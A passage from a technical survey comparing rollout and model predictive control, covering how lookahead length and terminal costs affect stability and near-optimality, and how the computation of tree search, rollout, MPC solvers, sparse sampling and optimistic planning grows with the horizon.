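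The recorded data also limit what the method can find. In a four-city problem, the best tour is ABDCA, and the controller looks two steps ahead. If it has recorded only the tour ACDBA, it repeats that tour, because every other plan ends in an unrecorded state. If it has also recorded the better tour ABCDA, it switches to that one. It finds the best tour only after someone adds a recording that starts from the partial tour ABD. More data cannot worsen the guaranteed upper bound on the cost, but the actual cost may not improve.

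### Where the resemblance ends

In practice, the two methods differ most in how they search. Rollout usually tries each control in turn, which suits chess moves or delivery routes. MPC usually deals with continuous quantities. Suppose a plant has four valves and the controller plans 20 steps ahead. With only ten settings per valve, there are 10^80 possible plans. Basic rollout would simulate the base policy after each of the 10,000 possible first controls. An MPC solver treats the 80 valve settings as continuous variables and adjusts them all at once, often by sequential quadratic programming, which replaces the problem with a series of simpler problems with quadratic costs and linear constraints.

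Such solvers need a model whose derivatives they can calculate, and they may stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. If a vehicle's current plan passes an obstacle on the left, small adjustments won't lead to a shorter route on the right. Rollout compares steering left directly with steering right, but it assumes that the base policy takes over afterwards. The two approaches can work together if the solver starts from a plan generated by rolling out a learned policy. When some of the controls are on/off switches, the solver needs mixed-integer programming, which can be very slow.

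MPC and rollout research also treat constraints differently. MPC theory mainly deals with limits that apply at each step, such as a maximum temperature, and MPC researchers usually prove feasibility and stability separately. Work on rollout often deals with limits on the whole plan, such as a budget. *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* proves feasibility and improvement with a single argument. It assigns an infinite cost to forbidden steps, so a policy with a finite cost never breaks a constraint.

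The difference between fixed plans and policies matters when the system is subject to chance. Standard MPC plans a fixed sequence of controls, whereas rollout simulates a policy that reacts to the simulated disturbances. Suppose the scalar system is x' = 2x + u + w, where the disturbance w is either 1 or −1, and the state must stay between −10 and 10. Under a fixed sequence of controls, the effect of each disturbance doubles at every later step. After four steps, the disturbances can shift the state by up to 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 in either direction, so no fixed sequence is guaranteed to keep the state within its limits. The policy u = −2x cancels each disturbance one step later, which keeps the state within 1 of zero from the first step on.

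An MPC controller that used a fixed plan to allow for every disturbance would therefore find no solution to an easy problem. Most controllers avoid this by planning as if there were no disturbances and using the next measurement to correct the error. Other versions of MPC optimise over reactive policies, which takes more computation. Rollout gets the reactions from its base policy but has to average over many simulations.

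### Terminal costs without a policy

In many MPC controllers, the terminal cost isn't the cost of any policy. It may come from a simplified model or a neural network, or be omitted. In the scalar system, a terminal cost of 2x² is below the optimal cost of 4.236x², so no policy can achieve it. It also fails the inequality, because the right-hand side is 3.667x². One-step lookahead with this terminal cost still gives a stable policy, with K = 5, and any K̃ above 1 gives a stable policy here. The inequality is therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary. If a terminal cost fails it, the designer needs another argument for stability, such as one based on a long enough window.

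Such controllers are not strictly rollout, because they have no base policy to improve. This may be why descriptions of the relationship vary so much. In *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, an overview that predates his 2005 survey, Bertsekas wrote only that some variations of rollout are related to MPC. *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control*, which he co-wrote, calls the two closely connected but says that MPC developed independently of dynamic programming. His 2024 paper makes the broadest claim, that the most common MPC design is ℓ-step lookahead with an approximate terminal cost. *Reducing the Prediction Horizon in NMPC* describes MPC as a way to reduce an infinite problem to a finite one, with no base policy. The 2024 claim correctly describes the algorithm, but the guarantee of improvement applies only to controllers that have a base policy or meet the inequality in some other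 way.

Bertsekas's broad description also covers the best-known game programs. AlphaZero's search and trained evaluation correspond to the optimised window and terminal cost of MPC, although AlphaZero's window consists of moves and countermoves. The 1996 version of TD-Gammon is closer to truncated rollout, because the dice make its tree of possibilities grow so fast that it can optimise over only one or two steps. Both programs have a training stage, which early MPC lacked, although many recent controllers learn their terminal cost from data. A good enough evaluation can also reduce the need for a long search. Bertsekas cites a chess program that plays at grandmaster level with one step of lookahead and a 270-million-parameter network.

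Unlike a chess program, whose rules never change, a controller may have to deal with a machine that wears out or carries a different load. Both MPC and rollout can adapt by planning with an updated model. Bertsekas proposes keeping the old policy as the base for rollout when the model changes, which avoids calculating a new optimal policy each time. Suppose the scalar system changes to x' = 2.5x + u. The old optimal policy, u = −1.618x, now has a cost of K = 16.3, compared with a new optimum of 6.41. Rollout from the old policy with the new model has K = 6.69, only 4% above the optimum. But if the coefficient rises above 2.618, the old policy no longer stabilises the system. Its cost is then infinite for every starting state except zero, and the controller needs a different base policy or terminal cost.

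## How far ahead must a controller look to be stable and nearly optimal?

A predictive controller with no terminal cost leaves out everything that happens after its window, but it can still be stable if the window is long enough. For the scalar system x' = 2x + u with stage cost x² + u², the window must be at least three steps long.

| Lookahead ℓ | Control | Next state | Cost K | Excess over optimum |
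|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2x | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | −x | x | infinite | infinite |
| 3 | −1.5x | 0.5x | 4.333 | 2.3% |
| 4 | −1.6x | 0.4x | 4.238 | 0.05% |
| 5 | −1.615x | 0.385x | 4.236 | 0.001% |

With one step, the controller minimises only x² + u², so it applies no control and the state doubles. With two steps, it also counts the square of the next state, so it chooses u = −x. This leaves the state where it is, and the cost is 2x² at every step forever. With three steps, the state halves each time.

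The Newton picture explains the threshold. Before the Newton step, the ℓ−1 value iterations raise K from zero to 1, 3, 4 and 4.2 for windows of two to five steps. One-step lookahead from K moves the state from x to 2x/(1+K), so it shrinks only if K is above 1. The slope of F also falls below 1 at this point. Bertsekas calls the range K > 1 the region of stability. He notes that for any terminal cost K̃ of zero or more, every ℓ above some threshold gives a stable policy.

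A stable policy may still be a bad one. With K̃ = 0.01, two-step lookahead starts its Newton step from 1.04, just inside the region of stability. The state shrinks by only 2% per step, and the total cost is more than twelve times the optimum. Further inside the region, each extra step of lookahead divides the excess cost by about 47, because one more value iteration divides the starting point's error by about 7 and the Newton step squares that factor.

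### A guarantee for discounted problems

In most problems nobody can calculate the lookahead policy's exact cost in this way. For discounted problems, there is a bound that depends only on the accuracy of J̃. If J̃ differs from J* by at most ε in every state, the cost of the ℓ-step lookahead policy exceeds the optimal cost by at most

2α^ℓ ε/(1−α)

Each step of the lookahead multiplies the largest error by at most α, so the estimated Q-factors are wrong by at most α^ℓ ε. As in the bound for rollout with approximate costs, each decision can lose up to twice this error, and summing the discounted losses gives the factor 1/(1−α).

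Suppose that α = 0.95, that J̃ may be wrong by up to 10, and that a loss of up to 1 is acceptable. The bound guarantees such a loss only if the controller looks at least 117 steps ahead, or 757 steps if α = 0.99. At α = 0.95, cutting the error in J̃ from 10 to 1 shortens the lookahead the bound requires by only 45 steps.

A two-state example in *Contractive Models*, a chapter of Bertsekas's book on abstract dynamic programming, shows that the bound for one-step lookahead cannot be improved without further assumptions. Let α be 0.9. In state 1 the decision-maker can stay, at a cost of 1.8, or move to state 2 at no cost. State 2 costs nothing and has no exit, so J* is zero in both states. Now let J̃ be −1 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, so that ε = 1. Staying then appears to cost 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9, the same as leaving. A decision-maker who breaks the tie by staying does so forever and incurs a total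 discounted cost of 18, which exactly equals the bound. Rawat gives the bound as α^ℓ ε, without the factor 2/(1−α), but that is only 0.9 here, less than the actual loss of 18.

Two-step lookahead solves this example. But for any lookahead length ℓ, one can build a similar problem in which the plan that looks best is always to incur the cost once more and leave at the next step.

### Why far fewer steps are usually enough

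The bound is conservative in the engine problem. With J̃ = 0, the largest error is 5.69, and the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only for lookaheads of 67 steps or more, although the manager needs only two steps to achieve this.

One reason is that decisions depend on differences between costs. The engine manager could therefore use J̃ values of 100 and 101 without loss, although they are wrong by about 95. The loss reaches the bound only if the errors favour the wrong control at every step.

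The bound also assumes that only discounting reduces the effect of a distant error. In the scalar system, α is 1, so the bound is infinite. But the controller brings the state towards zero, where errors in a quadratic terminal cost hardly matter. At each step, the optimal policy reduces the squared state to 14.6% of its previous value.

*Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control* (Li, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a guarantee for linear systems with quadratic costs. It applies when the terminal cost meets the inequality for stability, which in the scalar system means K̃ of at least 4.236. The excess K − K* is then at most 0.146^ℓ times the error K̃ − K*. For K̃ = 6.778, the bound is 0.37 for one step and 0.054 for two, while the true excess is 0.087 and 0.0018. The bound is loose because it leaves out the squaring effect of the Newton step. Li and colleagues also prove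 a bound that includes this effect, which is likely to be tighter when the window is long.

All these guarantees assume that the model is right and that the optimiser finds the best plan. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) deals with controllers that learn their model from data, and uses a bound with separate terms for model error, optimisation error and terminal error. Only the terminal error term contains the factor α^ℓ, so a longer lookahead can't remove the others.

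### When lookahead is exactly optimal

Bertsekas reports that in a discounted problem with finitely many states and controls, a long enough lookahead gives an exactly optimal policy, however bad J̃ is.

A finite problem has a smallest margin δ by which an optimal control is better than any non-optimal one. Once 2α^ℓ ε is less than δ, the errors are too small to reverse any comparison, so the controller chooses an optimal control. In the engine problem, the closest comparison is at high mileage, where replacing the engine is cheaper by 0.231. With this δ and J̃ = 0, the argument guarantees optimal decisions for a lookahead of 37 steps or more.

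The theorem doesn't help much in choosing a window, because calculating δ requires the optimal costs that lookahead was meant to avoid computing. It also doesn't carry over to continuous controls such as valve settings, where other controls can be arbitrarily close to the best one. In the scalar system, the excess cost keeps shrinking as the window lengthens but never reaches zero.

### Stability from a terminal cost

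Model predictive control usually has no discounting, so its designers have to establish stability before they can ask how much a policy loses. One way is to choose a terminal cost that satisfies the sequential improvement inequality and so acts as a Lyapunov function. *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) is the standard survey of this approach. When states or controls are limited, the designer usually adds a terminal set in which the inequality holds and from which the controller can continue without breaking a limit.

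With such a terminal cost, the policy is stable for every ℓ, including ℓ = 1, so the designer can choose ℓ for other reasons, such as handling more starting states or lowering the cost.

The terminal cost doesn't have to be accurate for a short lookahead to be stable and nearly optimal. With K̃ = 100, more than twenty times the true value of 4.236, the cost of one-step lookahead is 16% above the optimum and that of two-step lookahead only 0.3% above. With K̃ = 0, which is much closer to the true value, both are unstable. In this system, overestimating future costs is far safer than underestimating them, because it makes the controller apply too much control now, which is wasteful but brings the state close to zero.

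Li and colleagues propose using this tolerance to let the controller start from more states. Designers often take the terminal cost from the Riccati equation of the original problem. That cost is accurate but may be valid only in a small terminal set. Li and colleagues suggest other terminal costs and sets, and their analysis and numerical examples indicate that these hardly reduce performance.

### Stability from the window alone

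The other way to guarantee stability is to leave out the terminal cost and terminal set and make the window long enough. Ali Jadbabaie and John Hauser showed in 2005 that, under suitable conditions, some finite window is enough for stability. In 2008 Lars Grüne and Anders Rantzer developed a method for estimating the cost of the resulting policy.

Let V(x) be the cost of the plan that the controller finds from x. With a Lyapunov terminal cost, V falls by at least the stage cost in every cycle. Without one, each new plan includes a step that the previous plan ignored, so V may fall by less. Suppose that it still falls by at least a fixed share s of the stage cost:

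V(x') ≤ V(x) − s g(x,u), with 0 < s ≤ 1

Adding this up over all cycles shows that s times the total cost is at most V(x₀). The plan ignores all costs after the window, so V(x₀) is at most J*(x₀). The controller's total cost is therefore at most J*(x₀)/s.

In the scalar system with a three-step lookahead, V(x) is 4x². From x = 1, the controller moves the state to 0.5 at a stage cost of 3.25. V falls from 4 to 1, so s is 3/3.25, or about 0.92. With a two-step lookahead, the stage cost is 2 and the state stays at 1, so V doesn't fall and s is zero.

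Checking the inequality directly means solving the optimisation problem from every state. Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizon*, give a formula that needs much less information. For each window length i, it uses a number γᵢ such that the lowest cost over i steps is at most γᵢ times the lowest cost of a single step, from every state. With P = (γ₂−1)(γ₃−1)…(γ_ℓ−1) and G = γ₂γ₃…γ_ℓ, a valid share is

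s = 1 − (γ_ℓ−1)P/(G−P)

as long as this is positive. In the scalar system, the numbers from γ₂ onwards are 3, 4, 4.2, 4.231 and 4.235. The formula gives a negative result up to five steps and 0.076 for six, so it first guarantees stability with a window of six, twice what the controller really needs. The guaranteed cost at that point is still 13 times the optimum. It falls to 1.36 times the optimum with ten steps and 1.09 times with fourteen, although the true excess is already negligible at six. The formula is this cautious because it has to cover every system with the same γᵢ.

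Sometimes the designer knows only that the optimal cost never exceeds M times the lowest cost of one step. Grüne and colleagues show that stability is then certain if

ℓ ≥ 2 + ln(M−1)/(ln M − ln(M−1))

This requires 7 steps for the scalar system, where M is 4.236. It requires 23 for M = 10 and 460 for M = 100. If the controller carries out the first half of each plan before planning again, a window of 14 steps is enough for the guarantee when M = 10, and 138 when M = 100. But the controller then can't respond to a disturbance until it finishes that half.

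M is large if the system takes a long time to return to its target, or if the costs first rise on the way there. Grüne and colleagues find that the rise is the more serious obstacle. For any given window, the condition holds if the rise is small enough, even if the costs then fall slowly, but it can fail if the rise is too large, however fast they fall.

The designer can also influence M through the stage cost. In the scalar system, the stage cost x² + 0.1u² penalizes control only lightly, and two steps are enough. With x² + 10u², the controller needs four steps, and the formula with M guarantees stability only for horizons of at least 108 steps. *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2022) likewise finds that, in continuous time, the window needed for stability depends on how rapidly the optimal controller drives the stage cost to zero.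 But changing the stage cost changes the objective, so this works only when the costs are there for tuning and don't measure real money or fuel.

A designer who leaves out the terminal cost does not have to find one, but usually needs a longer window, and each added step increases the computation for every decision. Grüne and colleagues also assume that the optimisation always has a solution, which a terminal set would help to ensure.

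### Foreseeing disturbances

The window also lets the controller use forecasts, for example of tomorrow's electricity demand. Researchers measure the value of forecasts by regret, the difference between the controller's total cost and that of a policy chosen with full knowledge of the future. Chenkai Yu and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, the regret of predictive control falls exponentially with the number of future disturbances known in advance. Yiheng Lin and colleagues extended the result in 2021 to linear systems that change over time and to a wider class of costs.

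The scalar system shows where the exponential comes from. Add a disturbance, so that x' = 2x + u + w, and let the terminal cost be 4.236x². If the controller knows that w will be 1 in the current step, it should lower its control by 0.809. If the same disturbance will instead arrive one step later, the reduction should be only 0.309, and for delays of two and three steps it should be 0.118 and 0.045. Each figure is 38% of the one before, because the controller will have time to deal with later disturbances as they approach.

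Suppose that the disturbances stay between −1 and 1 and that the controller foresees four of them, including the present one. Ignoring the later ones shifts the control by at most 0.028 and adds at most 0.004 to the regret at each step. Each further forecast divides this bound on the regret by about 7. The total regret still grows with the length of the task, but one or two more forecasts are enough to offset a tenfold increase in length.

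These results require exact forecasts, controls that can steer the system in a limited number of steps, and costs that rise at a steady minimum rate as the state moves away from its target. Without any forecasts, a controller can still limit its regret by planning for the worst case. *On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon* (2023) proves that such a controller is stable and has finite regret if its terminal cost and terminal set are suitable.

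Other work finds a similar exponential decay without forecasts. *On receding-horizon approximation in time-varying optimal control* (2023) derives a condition for linear systems that change over time that lets a designer calculate the window needed for a chosen performance loss.

*The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control* (2018) relates the control error to the window length T and the quality of the terminal cost, for a class of nonlinear systems that start close to their target. The terminal cost is a Taylor approximation of J* around the target, of order k. The error shrinks exponentially with (k+1)T. By this estimate, raising k from 1 to 3 speeds up the decay as much as doubling T.

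In simulations of random linear systems with ten state variables, *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (2023) found that the loss levelled off quickly as the lookahead window grew. When the model was inaccurate, a one-step window was sometimes best.

### Rewards just beyond the window

In all these results, bad states are costly immediately or soon after. If the decisive cost comes after the window ends, lengthening the window may not help until it includes that cost.

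Suppose a traveller looks k steps ahead and has no terminal cost. At a fork, the left-hand road costs 0.01 on the first step and nothing afterwards. The right-hand road costs nothing for k steps and then 1 on the next, and the traveller cannot change roads. The traveller compares 0.01 with 0, takes the right-hand road and loses 0.99. If each road leads to another fork after k+1 steps, the traveller repeats the mistake. A journey of H steps has H/(k+1) forks, so the total loss is 0.99 × H/(k+1). With H = 60 and k = 5, the traveller takes the wrong road ten times and loses 9.9. Raising the final cost of 1 can make the loss arbitrarily large.

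The worst case thus grows in proportion to H/(k+1), but only because the delay grows with k. If the delay is fixed at six steps, looking two, three or five steps ahead doesn't reduce the traveller's loss, but looking six steps ahead eliminates it. The formula of Grüne and colleagues doesn't apply to this problem because the lowest cost of one step from the fork is zero and the lowest cost of the whole journey is not, so no γᵢ can relate the two.

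Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, study this problem in language-model agents. They treat step-by-step reasoning as a rule that picks the action with the highest current score. They prove that if the score carries no information about later rewards, such an agent may earn nothing in a task where another policy earns an arbitrarily large reward. Keeping several partial plans and ranking them by the same scores doesn't help, because the best plan can be dropped after the first step. In some of these tasks, simulating one step ahead is enough to find the best policy.

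They also tested the idea on questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts. Each question came with a part of the database guaranteed to contain a path to the answer. As the required path grew longer, accuracy fell rapidly for the agent that picked one link at a time and more slowly for the agent that simulated what would follow. The first decision accounted for most of the difference. All the agents performed equally well when forced to start with the correct link, and all failed when forced to start with a tempting wrong one. The tests used LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model from 2024, so the results are better evidence about short lookahead than about what current models can do.

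The worst case depends as much on the missing terminal cost as on the short window. If the traveller's J̃ assigns a cost of 1 to the right road, one step of lookahead is enough to choose the left road at every fork, however long the delay. J̃ can even be wrong by almost 0.5 in each state without changing the decision. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) shows more generally that, in undiscounted problems, one-step lookahead with an error of at most ε in the terminal cost loses at most 2ε per step, or 2Nε over N steps.

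The length of the delay doesn't appear in this bound, but it affects how hard a good J̃ is to obtain. The traveller, or whoever prepares J̃ in advance, has to learn about the cost at the end of the right road from a longer search, earlier journeys or knowledge of the problem.

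## How fast does the cost of computation grow with the horizon?

Each extra step of lookahead multiplies the computation if the controller compares every control at every step, but only adds to it if the controller simulates a fixed policy or solves a smooth optimisation problem one step at a time.

If the future branches into B possibilities at each step, a full tree search over D steps has to examine about B^D possible futures. Tesauro and Galperin contrast this with rollout, which runs N simulations of D steps for each of B controls and so takes about N·B·D steps. The computation for a model predictive controller can grow in proportion to D or to D^3, depending on the solver.

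| Method | Work | Increase from 10 steps to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree search, 10 branches per step | B^D | 10 billion times |
| Rollout, N simulations per control | N·B·D | 2 times |
| MPC with a general-purpose solver | D³ | 8 times |
| MPC with a structured solver | D | 2 times |

These methods differ in what their computation achieves. A full tree search optimises every decision within D steps, while basic rollout optimises only the first. The MPC solvers in the table optimise all D steps, but only for smooth, deterministic problems, and their plan may be only locally optimal.

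### From a budget to a depth

A full tree search with a budget of n evaluations reaches a depth of about log n / log B, where B is the number of choices at each step. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so ten times the computation adds log 10 / log 35, or about 0.65 of a move, counting each player's moves separately. A million evaluations reach about 3.9 moves ahead, and a billion reach about 5.8.

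Chance makes the tree wider. In backgammon, there are 21 different rolls of two dice and about 20 legal plays for each, which makes about 420 branches per turn. A million evaluations then reach only 2.3 turns ahead. Tesauro and Galperin's rollout program made about a million decisions for each move it played and compared about 20 plays for each decision, which makes about 20 million evaluations. A full tree search with that many evaluations would reach only 2.8 turns ahead, while the program's simulations ran to the end of the game, typically 25 to 30 turns away. A full tree of 25 turns would have more than 10^65 branches.

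The formula N·B·D slightly understates the computation that rollout needs, because N may have to grow with D. If every simulated step adds independent noise of the same size, the variance of the total cost grows in proportion to D. N must then grow in proportion to D to keep the sampling error constant, so the total computation grows with D², which is still far slower than exponential growth.

### Why the cost of MPC can grow linearly

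For the plant with four valves and a window of 20 steps, a general-purpose solver can treat the 80 valve settings as one block of unknowns. Solving a system of 80 linear equations takes roughly 80³, or 512,000, operations, and doubling the window multiplies this by eight.

*Application of Interior-Point Methods to Model Predictive Control*, by Rao, Wright and Rawlings, presents a solver whose computation grows linearly with the length of the window. Each state depends directly only on the state and control just before it, so the solver can work backwards through the window one step at a time, using the Riccati recursion. For the scalar system x' = 2x + u, each step backwards is one application of F(K) = 4K/(1+K) + 1, so a window of 20 steps takes 20 small calculations. The solver doesn't need to search a tree, because the single number K summarizes the best continuation from every possible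 state.

With several state variables, K becomes a matrix, and the work per step grows with the cube of the combined number of states and controls. A plant with ten state variables and four valves needs about 14³ = 2,744 operations per step and 55,000 for the whole window, roughly a tenth of the general-purpose solver's total. By the same rough count, the general-purpose solver needs fewer operations for windows of up to six steps.

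When the dynamics are nonlinear or the controls have limits, the solver has to repeat this calculation several times. According to *Exploiting Micro-Structure in the Generalized Riccati Recursion for Optimal Control* (2026), solving these linear-quadratic subproblems often takes most of the solver's time.

Extra processors don't speed up the standard recursion much. *πMPC* (2026) calls it inherently sequential, because each step needs the result of the one before. Sousa-Pinto and Orban (2025), in *Dual-Regularized Riccati Recursions for Interior-Point Optimal Control*, use a parallel version that splits the window into short intervals. It calculates the cost of getting from any state at the start of each interval to any state at the end, then merges neighbouring intervals in pairs. A window of 64 steps takes six rounds of merging, and doubling the window adds only one more. The time grows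 with the logarithm of the window length, provided there are enough processors to do all the merging in a round at once. In benchmarks, their solver was competitive with leading alternatives on moderate problems and gained substantially as the window and the number of variables and constraints grew.

Linear growth depends on the problem being smooth. If one of the valves can only be open or shut, a window of 20 steps has 2^20, or about a million, possible switching plans, and each further step doubles the number. Solvers can rule out many of these plans early, but they aren't guaranteed to avoid exponential growth in general.

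### Sparse sampling

When controls have random results, a full tree needs a branch for every possible next state, and there may be infinitely many. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a controller can choose nearly optimal controls from a small random part of this tree. The controller needs only a simulator that takes a state and a control and returns a stage cost and a random next state.

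The algorithm tries each of k controls C times from the current state. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of H, where it sets the remaining cost to zero. It then works back up, averaging the C results for each control and taking the lowest average as the cost of the state. The work is about (kC)^H, which for three controls, ten samples and five steps is 30^5, or about 24 million. This number doesn't depend on how many states each control can lead to, even if there are infinitely many.

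Ten samples give a very poor picture of which next states are likely, but the Bellman equation needs only their average cost, which is much easier to estimate. Errors also don't build up without limit. If sampling adds an error of at most λ at each level, the error with h levels to go satisfies

β_h = α(λ + β_(h−1))

so discounting shrinks the errors from deeper levels on the way up. The final error is at most λ/(1−α) plus a term for the costs beyond depth H, and neither depends on the number of states.

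However, the values of H and C that give this guarantee are enormous. Suppose there are two controls, stage costs lie between 0 and 1, and α = 0.9, so no policy costs more than 10. To guarantee an expected loss of at most 1, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues require a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per control, or a tree with roughly 10^872 branches. Users of the method therefore have to choose a much smaller tree and give up the guarantee.

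Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation. Discounting makes deep errors matter less, so the algorithm can take fewer samples at deeper levels, which reduces the running time to about its square root. It can put an estimated cost-to-go at the bottom of the tree instead of zero. It can also merge branches that reach the same state at the same level, so exponential growth is a problem only when branches rarely meet. If only M different states are reachable, no level of the merged tree has more than M nodes, and the tree grows linearly with depth. The engine problem has only two states, so looking 20 steps ahead takes ten times as much work as looking two steps ahead.

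Without such structure, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree of depth H in which all the leaves are alike except one, chosen at random, that is much better than the rest. The path to a leaf gives no clue to where the better one is, so the number of simulator calls needed to find it grows as 2^H. With α = 0.9, a cost of 1 incurred 21 steps ahead still has a discounted value above 0.1, and a tree of that depth has about two million leaves. With α = 0.99, the same is true of a cost 229 steps ahead, and the tree has about 10^69 leaves.

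### Optimistic planning

In most problems, a planner gets some clues along the way about which plans are promising. *Optimistic planning of deterministic systems* (Hren and Munos, 2008) compares two ways of exploring the tree when the computing budget is limited and may not be known in advance. Uniform exploration completes each level before starting the next, while optimistic exploration always extends the most promising partial plan.

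Let all stage costs lie between 0 and 1. The lowest total a partial plan could still achieve is its discounted cost so far, since all later costs might be zero. The optimistic planner therefore always extends the partial plan with the lowest discounted cost so far. When the budget runs out and the deepest plan has d steps, the loss from the recommended first control is at most α^d/(1−α).

The planner never extends a plan whose cost so far exceeds the optimal total, because some part of an optimal plan is always available at a lower or equal cost. So it spends its whole budget on plans that could still turn out to be nearly optimal. *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2019) sets out how this determines the growth rate. If the number of nearly optimal partial plans of length d grows as κ^d, then the loss after n extensions shrinks as

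n^(−log(1/α)/log κ)

where κ lies between 1 and the number of controls. Uniform exploration has the same rate with the full number of controls in place of κ.

With α = 0.9, halving the bound on the loss requires searching about 6.6 steps deeper. With two controls, uniform exploration needs 2^6.6, or about 96, times the budget to do this. An optimistic planner needs about 14 times the budget if κ = 1.5 and 3.3 times if κ = 1.2. If κ = 1, each halving takes a fixed number of additional extensions.

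The last case arises, for example, if the right control always costs 0 and the wrong one always costs 1. The optimistic planner then follows the optimal path, and after 100 extensions its loss is at most 0.0003. With the same budget, uniform exploration completes six levels, which guarantees only that the loss is at most 5.3. At the other extreme, if all costs are zero until the last step, the planner has the same difficulty as the traveller who met a cost just beyond the window. Every partial plan looks equally promising, so optimism gains nothing.

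In *Open Loop Optimistic Planning*, Bubeck and Munos (2010) studied sequences of actions with noisy results. They found that uniform planning achieves the best possible worst-case rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Their optimistic planner does much better only when few of the sequences are nearly optimal.

In *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards*, Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues (2019) argue that κ = 1 is common in planning. For problems without noise, they use a planner that doesn't need the range of the costs as an input. The number of plans it extends at depth h is proportional to 1/h. With a budget of 1,000 extensions, it can extend up to 66 plans at depth 2, 13 at depth 10 and one at depth 133. Uniform exploration with two controls would use up the same budget within the first ten levels.

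The reachable depth also depends on the simulator. If the simulator can restart only from the initial state, the planner must replay all h steps of a plan before extending it. Bartlett and colleagues show that this reduces the greatest reachable depth from order n to order √n, ignoring logarithms. For κ above 1, the loss still shrinks at the same rate.

### Pruning and Monte Carlo tree search

In two-player games, alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of evaluations without changing the result, so a program can search deeper. Once one reply shows that a move is worse than an alternative, the program doesn't examine the other replies. This saves nothing if the program examines the worst moves first, but if it examines the best moves first, a search to depth D takes about B^(D/2) evaluations. In chess, a million evaluations then reach a depth of almost eight moves instead of four.

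Monte Carlo tree search gives up this certainty to concentrate on promising branches. Each simulation starts at the current state and follows the tree, choosing controls that have done well or that the program has rarely tried. It then adds a new state to the tree, continues to the end of the window, and updates the average results of the controls along the path. After many simulations, the program compares these averages to pick a first control.

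The averages can be misleading if the best plan lies in a branch where most plans are bad. Leurent and Maillard (2019) note that UCT, the most popular version, can then need a number of simulations that grows at least doubly exponentially with the depth D, which is much worse than uniform planning. At a rate of 2^(2^D), for example, a depth of five would take about four billion simulations, although two controls allow only 32 five-step plans.

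A planner can also prune with certainty when outcomes are random, if it keeps track of how much probability it hasn't sampled. Suppose costs range from 0 to 10, and the outcomes sampled for one control carry 90% of the probability and cost 2 on average. The true expected cost is then between 1.8 and 2.8, so the planner can discard any control that is certain to cost more than 2.8. In *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, Massas and Indelman (2026) develop bounds of this kind for planning against the worst case in a set of possible models. Their planner can stop as soon as the bounds show that one first control is the best. But the full tree still grows exponentially with the horizon, and the time needed to reach certainty depends on how quickly the samples cover most of the probability.

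### Simulating more and optimising less

Truncated rollout avoids exponential growth by optimising only the first few steps. With ten controls and no randomness, optimising two steps and simulating the next 20 takes about 2,000 simulated steps, whereas a full search over all 22 steps would compare 10^22 plans. In exchange, the decision-maker accepts the base policy's choices in the simulated part.

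This sacrifice can be small. In the scalar system with no terminal cost, three optimised steps give a policy whose cost is 2.3% above the optimum. One optimised step followed by two simulated steps of the base policy u = −1.2x gives a policy whose cost is 0.05% above it. Simulation does better here because the base policy's higher costs partly make up for the missing terminal cost.

Bertsekas's scheme of choosing the agents' moves one at a time reduces the number of comparisons rather than the number of optimised steps. With m agents and five moves each, it takes 5m comparisons instead of 5^m. The scheme splits one decision into m smaller ones, which adds intermediate states where only some of the agents have chosen. A method that stores a table of states would need a larger table, but rollout only handles the states it reaches.

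With ten agents and a budget of ten million simulations, rollout over joint moves could run about one simulation per joint move, while the sequential version could run 200,000 per move. Bertsekas thinks the sequential version is unlikely to get stuck in practice, because base policies are usually too simple to be optimal for each agent separately. He also says it is generally unclear which version performs better.

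### Parallel processors and coarser plans

Parallel processors shorten the time a calculation takes without reducing the work. They suit rollout well because the simulations are independent. Tesauro and Galperin reported an efficiency of about 90% on 16 to 32 processors. At that efficiency, 32 processors do the work of about 29 and could reduce the sampling error by a factor of more than five in the same time. In a full tree search in chess, even perfect use of 32 processors adds less than one move to the search depth.

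Tree search is harder to divide up, because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones. *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for a planner that finds routes through mazes by searching over path segments, each generated by a neural network. In medium mazes, the original version of this planner took 8 to 10 times as long as a similar planner without search. In giant mazes, it took 30 to 40 times as long.

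Yoon and colleagues made the search up to 100 times faster in two ways. They ran many searches at once and updated the shared tree only after the batch had finished. They also planned with widely spaced points along the path, which reduces the number of segments. With three options per segment, 20 segments allow about 3.5 billion combinations (3^20), while four longer segments allow only 81. Large batches make the search rely on outdated results, and points that are too far apart can leave out details the plan needs. On their test problems, the combined method performed as well as the original or better.

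### Seeing the future before acting

Transition look-ahead is a different kind of lookahead, which gives the agent information about chance events before they happen. In *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) study an agent that sees, before acting, which states it would reach with any sequence of ℓ actions. A driver whose navigation app reports traffic on the roads ahead has information of this kind.

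Suppose an agent has two controls, and each leads with equal probability to a state with a cost-to-go of 0 or 10, independently of the other. An ordinary planner expects a cost of 5 however deep it searches, because it knows only the probabilities. An agent with one-step transition look-ahead sees both results first and pays 10 only if both are bad, so its expected cost is 2.5. In the Bellman equation, the minimum moves inside the average:

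J*(x) = E{ min over u of [ g(x,u) + α J*(next state revealed for u) ] }

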